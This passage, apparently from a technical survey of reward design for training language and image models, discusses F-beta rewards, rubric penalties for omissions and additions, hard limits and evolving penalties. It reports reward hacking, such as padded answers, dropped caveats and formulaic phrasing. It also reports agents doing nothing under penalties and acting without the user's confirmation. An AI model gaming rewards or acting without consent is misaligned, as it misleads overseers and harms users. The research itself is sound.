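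Developers can measure how often a judge misses omissions by introducing some deliberately. *MetaRubric* (2026) removes the evidence that a criterion requires and checks whether the judge still gives credit. Developers can also broaden a penalty without changing its size. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) lets a model rewrite a penalty criterion to catch subtler or partial versions of the same fault, but does not let it change the points.

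### Both errors in one score

The F-beta score generalizes F1 so that a developer can choose how much more recall matters than precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 favors recall, and a β below 1 favors precision. On long lists, an omission costs roughly β² times as much as an addition. With 20 requested items, starting from a perfect output:

| β | Drop from one omission | Drop from one addition |
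|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.0% |

*LongRLVR* (2026) suggests β = 2 for training a model to find evidence in long documents, so that collecting all the necessary evidence takes priority. The model also earns part of its reward only if its final answer is correct.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, applied F-beta to medical rubrics, because ordinary training on them made a model's answers almost four times as long. They used the usual rubric score as recall and measured precision in four steps:

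1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and drops greetings, headings and the like.
2. It matches each criterion to the sentences that help meet it. Each criterion has one credit, which those sentences share equally, so three sentences making the same point get a third each.
3. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for that answer.
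4. The model separately checks each sentence for factual errors. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

They compared this reward with several others. The "preferred" column shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
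| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | n/a | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, heavier absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage, two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| One overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| F1, model asked if each sentence is needed | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| F1, shared credits | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

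Increasing the weight of the absence criteria hardly changed the answers. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out, listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong, and giving a criterion more weight doesn't help it catch faults it doesn't describe. Two general criteria, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and correct, did little better. Checking each sentence roughly doubled precision and kept most of the gain in recall.

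The overall preference did almost as well with GPT-5.4 as the shared-credit reward, but it lost more coverage. *ClaimDiff-RL* found a similar problem in captioning, where models could raise a single overall score by saying less.

The advantage of shared credits over simply asking whether each sentence is needed is less certain than it appears in the table. With a different judge prompt, GPT-5.4 preferred the two trained models almost equally often (84.8% and 84.6%). A separate test does support shared credits. Deleting the 40% of sentences they ranked as least necessary barely reduced recall, while deleting sentences by the simpler method's ranking steadily reduced it. No people judged the answers. The method also treats a sentence as unnecessary if it doesn't help meet any criterion, so it can penalize a welcome addition that the rubric's writer didn't foresee.

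The best β was close to 1. At β = 1.25, recall was 35.8 and precision was 49.0. At β = 2, recall was no higher (35.5) and precision fell to 43.6. Using a plain average of recall and precision instead gave a recall of 26.2 and a precision of 55.3, because high precision could make up for low recall, which the harmonic mean in F-beta makes harder.

### Separate rewards for presence and absence

In October 2026, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained image generators with three rewards:

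- The preference reward predicts which image people would choose. They tried PickScore and a new reward model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare images.
- The faithfulness reward checks presence. Gemini wrote an average of 18 yes-or-no questions for each of 10,000 prompts, and the reward is the share that a vision-language model answers "yes". If a requested object is missing, questions about its color or position automatically count as "no".
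- The constraint reward checks mostly for absence, with questions about forbidden items, the background, the style, and prominent objects nobody requested. It is also the share of "yes" answers.

A classifier labeled each prompt strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applied only to the 31% it labeled strict. A user who asks for a spaceship with "no background" has ruled out scenery, but one who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style might welcome some flowers. In a check of 400 prompts, people agreed with the classifier 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

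The method standardizes each reward, as the image-editing method ARRO does, then adds them with equal weights:

R = z(preference) + z(faithfulness) + g × z(constraint)

Here g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev and had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compare the trained model's images with the original model's on 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model.

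| Rewards used | Arena reward, Gemini | Arena reward, GPT | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| All three, constraint on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% | 52.0% | 49.9% |
| All three, constraint on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.2% | 58.1% | 61.1% |

When trained on faithfulness alone, the model won only about 37% of comparisons, and its images lost detail. Adding faithfulness to preference improved the results in every column, but it could also encourage additions. When a prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, perhaps because the horse made the requested toy easier to recognize.

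Adding the constraint reward for strict prompts raised the win rate in all four columns, by 0.4 to 7.4 percentage points. The paper's text reports gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points according to Gemini, but its table supports only 5.3 and 0.4. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and each version was trained only once. On a second generator, Ideogram 4, the same addition helped in all four comparisons, by 1.3 to 15.2 points.

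Applying the constraint reward to every prompt was sometimes worse than leaving it out. With PickScore, it lowered the win rate from 57.7% to 52.0%, as judged by Gemini. In one example, it removed unwanted decoration but also reduced the background to flat white. Training that penalizes additions therefore needs a way to identify prompts that leave room for them.

These results don't show which of the two rewards matters more, because no run kept the constraint reward and dropped the faithfulness reward. The rewards also overlap, since two of the five constraint questions in each of the paper's two worked examples check for something the prompt requested, such as a round logo.

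People then voted on the final models without knowing which was which. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 on Arena's scale, which corresponds to the trained version winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The trained version also averaged in a second training run with extra safeguards. Nobody voted on a version without the constraint reward, so the votes can't show how much that reward contributed.

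### Hard limits

A hard limit stops a model from making up for a serious error by doing well elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward falls to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *V-Rubrics* (2026) applies its limit to faults instead, so a confirmed fault cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion.

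A limit can also cancel only the reward that encouraged the fault. Ban and colleagues found that their generator sometimes added garbled text or drifted toward photographic realism when the prompt asked for another style. When they rewarded images without these faults, the win rate was 52.6%. When a detected fault instead canceled any positive preference reward, the win rate was 63.5%. An image then earned nothing for avoiding the fault, unlike the blank canvas in the first section. Training without fault detectors did just as well (64.2%), so cancellation was a better use of the detectors than a bonus, but not clearly better than having no detectors.

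Limits are only as reliable as the lists and detectors they depend on. Chen and colleagues note that a reward based on a written list of acceptable answers gives no credit for correct answers missing from the list and gives credit for wrong answers on it. Training can't reveal either mistake because the list is its only definition of a correct answer.

For agents, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, define the ideal reward as a product:

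reward = task score × (1 if no forbidden event occurred, otherwise 0)

A monitor checks every step, so an agent that does something forbidden and then restores the original state still gets zero. An agent that does nothing also gets zero, because its task score is zero. The reinforcement learning stage used only ordinary tasks, and the agent had learned caution from examples beforehand, so the study doesn't test how well the product works as a training reward. That stage raised the agent's task success from 49.7% to 54.2% and lowered the share of attacks it avoided from 66.3% to 64.3%.

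*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) subtracts a penalty for each forbidden action and keeps a separate reward for finishing the task. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained this way averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 when trained only on the outcome. It also took about three times as many productive actions. Success rates were similar but very low (9.7% and 12.2%), so this benchmark can't show whether the penalty would make a capable agent less successful. In simpler simulated tasks, success stayed high.

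When Li and Shi used the penalty without the outcome reward, the agent learned to do nothing, and task success fell to zero in every run. To address this kind of risk in medical answers, *Baichuan-M3* scales the penalty for false claims according to how well the answer performs the task.

### When fixing one fault creates another

Training can produce unwanted additions that nobody thought to penalize. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore update a list of penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model checks 32 recent answers and their scores for unwanted patterns that the reward model seems to favor. It can add one penalty at a time, and a penalty lapses when no answer in the sample triggers it. An answer loses 0.5 points for each active penalty it triggers.

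They tested this on counseling replies and short stories. Scores range from 1 to 6 on the first benchmark below and from 0 to 100 on the second.

| Training | Counseling, best | Counseling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". All 35 penalties in these two runs are for something present in the text, such as several questions at once or an unrequested lecture, rather than for an omission. This is partly because the instructions suggest looking for padding and formulaic phrases. A reviewer who sees only answers may also have trouble noticing what they all leave out. The penalties could therefore have encouraged omissions, but the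 counseling scores rose on all five measures, including assessment and clinical accuracy.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 comparisons that favored answers without the penalized habits. A model trained with the repaired reward model again improved at first and then got worse, mostly because of different habits.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give this problem its name. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model that tends to favor confident answers, and subtracted points for length. Four runs at each setting gave these averages:

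| | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | unchanged | unchanged |

The length penalty shortened the answers. But caveats add length, and the reward model scored confident answers higher, so both trained the model to drop its caveats. A length penalty meant to discourage additions can therefore remove something the user needed.

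Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a reward correction that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, because the result depends on what the model learns to write under the new reward. They recommend using the corrected reward to train models or select answers, starting from at least two different models, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to rule out a shift. By the same reasoning, a developer who raises the penalty for additions should count omissions in the newly trained model's output, not only in old examples.

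### Equal weights, or a heavier penalty for one error?

Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows how much harm each error does. Ban and colleagues used them without tuning, and they worked for two image generators. But equally weighted rewards can still penalize the two errors differently. In their worked examples, the faithfulness reward had 8 or 16 questions and the constraint reward had 5, so before standardizing, one failed question lowered the faithfulness reward by 6 to 13 percentage points and the constraint reward by 20.

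**Heavier penalties on omissions** make sense when users can easily ignore extras but can't notice gaps. A reader can skip a needless paragraph, but a doctor reading a colleague's note can't see that an allergy is missing. If judges also miss omissions, the learned penalty will be too small. But many rubrics already reward almost nothing except the presence of required content, so more weight on omissions could produce still longer answers. *Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight during training toward criteria the model hasn't yet met. This can help with neglected requirements, but it only moves weight among listed criteria, so an unlisted addition still goes unpenalized.

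**Heavier penalties on additions** make sense when extras are false, hard to remove or irreversible. The request limits how many things a model can omit, but not how many it can add. Additions can also be easier to check. Li and Shi argue that software can reliably detect a forbidden action but often can't tell whether an agent is making progress, and they advise developers to penalize "*commission*, never omission". Some omissions can be restated as commissions that a program can detect. For example, "the agent didn't verify the customer's identity" becomes "the agent opened the account before verifying the customer's identity".

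If a reward checks only the result, an agent can also learn to act without the user's permission. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a customer-service agent was rewarded based on the final state of a database, and it learned to go ahead even when it never received the user's confirmation.

Penalizing additions more heavily can lead a model to do less of what was asked, as with the captioner that stopped mentioning real objects, but this isn't inevitable. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) found that telling models to preserve existing code reduced unnecessary edits by about a third and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Developers can also train models on examples where the right response is to change nothing. These made up 13,749 of the 65,914 training examples (21%) in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026).

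Each of these arguments depends on facts about the task, so **weights based on the cost of each error** are easier to defend than a rule for all omissions or all additions. A rough estimate is

expected cost = q × (p × r + (1 − p) × h)

where q is the chance that the user would mind, p is the chance that they catch the error in time, r is the cost of fixing it and h is the harm if it remains. Severity raises h, and reversibility lowers r. If an error is hard to check for, p falls, and a careful user also has to spend time checking outputs that turn out to be fine.

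Reversibility may be the easiest of these quantities to build into a reward for agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes earlier work that penalized agents for making a previous state unreachable, and other work that used the usual order of events to learn which actions are reversible.

### The same two errors in an image and on a website

Suppose a shop owner asks for a picture of three mugs on a shelf. If the picture has only two, the owner spends two minutes generating another. If it has three mugs and a plant, the owner minds the plant one time in four and generates another picture only then, so the owner loses half a minute on average. Training should therefore penalize the omission four times as much as the addition.

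The owner then asks an agent to delete three old photos from the shop's website. If the agent deletes only two, deleting the third takes the owner two minutes. If it also deletes a fourth, and the owner again minds one time in four, the average time lost depends on whether the photo can be recovered. If it can't, and taking a new one takes an hour, the average is 15 minutes, so the addition should carry 7.5 times the penalty of the omission.

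Now suppose the website keeps deleted photos for 30 days, restoring one takes two minutes, and the owner has an 80% chance of noticing the deletion within that period. The average time lost to the extra deletion falls to 0.25 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 60), or 3.4 minutes, which is 1.7 times the time lost to the omission. All these times and probabilities are invented, but the example shows that a recovery period can change the right weighting more than the choice between F1 and F2 does.

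Leaving out a requested step can also be the worse error for an agent. If the owner asked for a backup before the deletions and the agent skipped it, the loss could be permanent even if the agent deleted exactly the right photos.

A penalty may not be enough to keep an agent from taking irreversible actions, since the reward for finishing more tasks could outweigh it. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent that learns to stop before payments and deletions and hand control back to the user.
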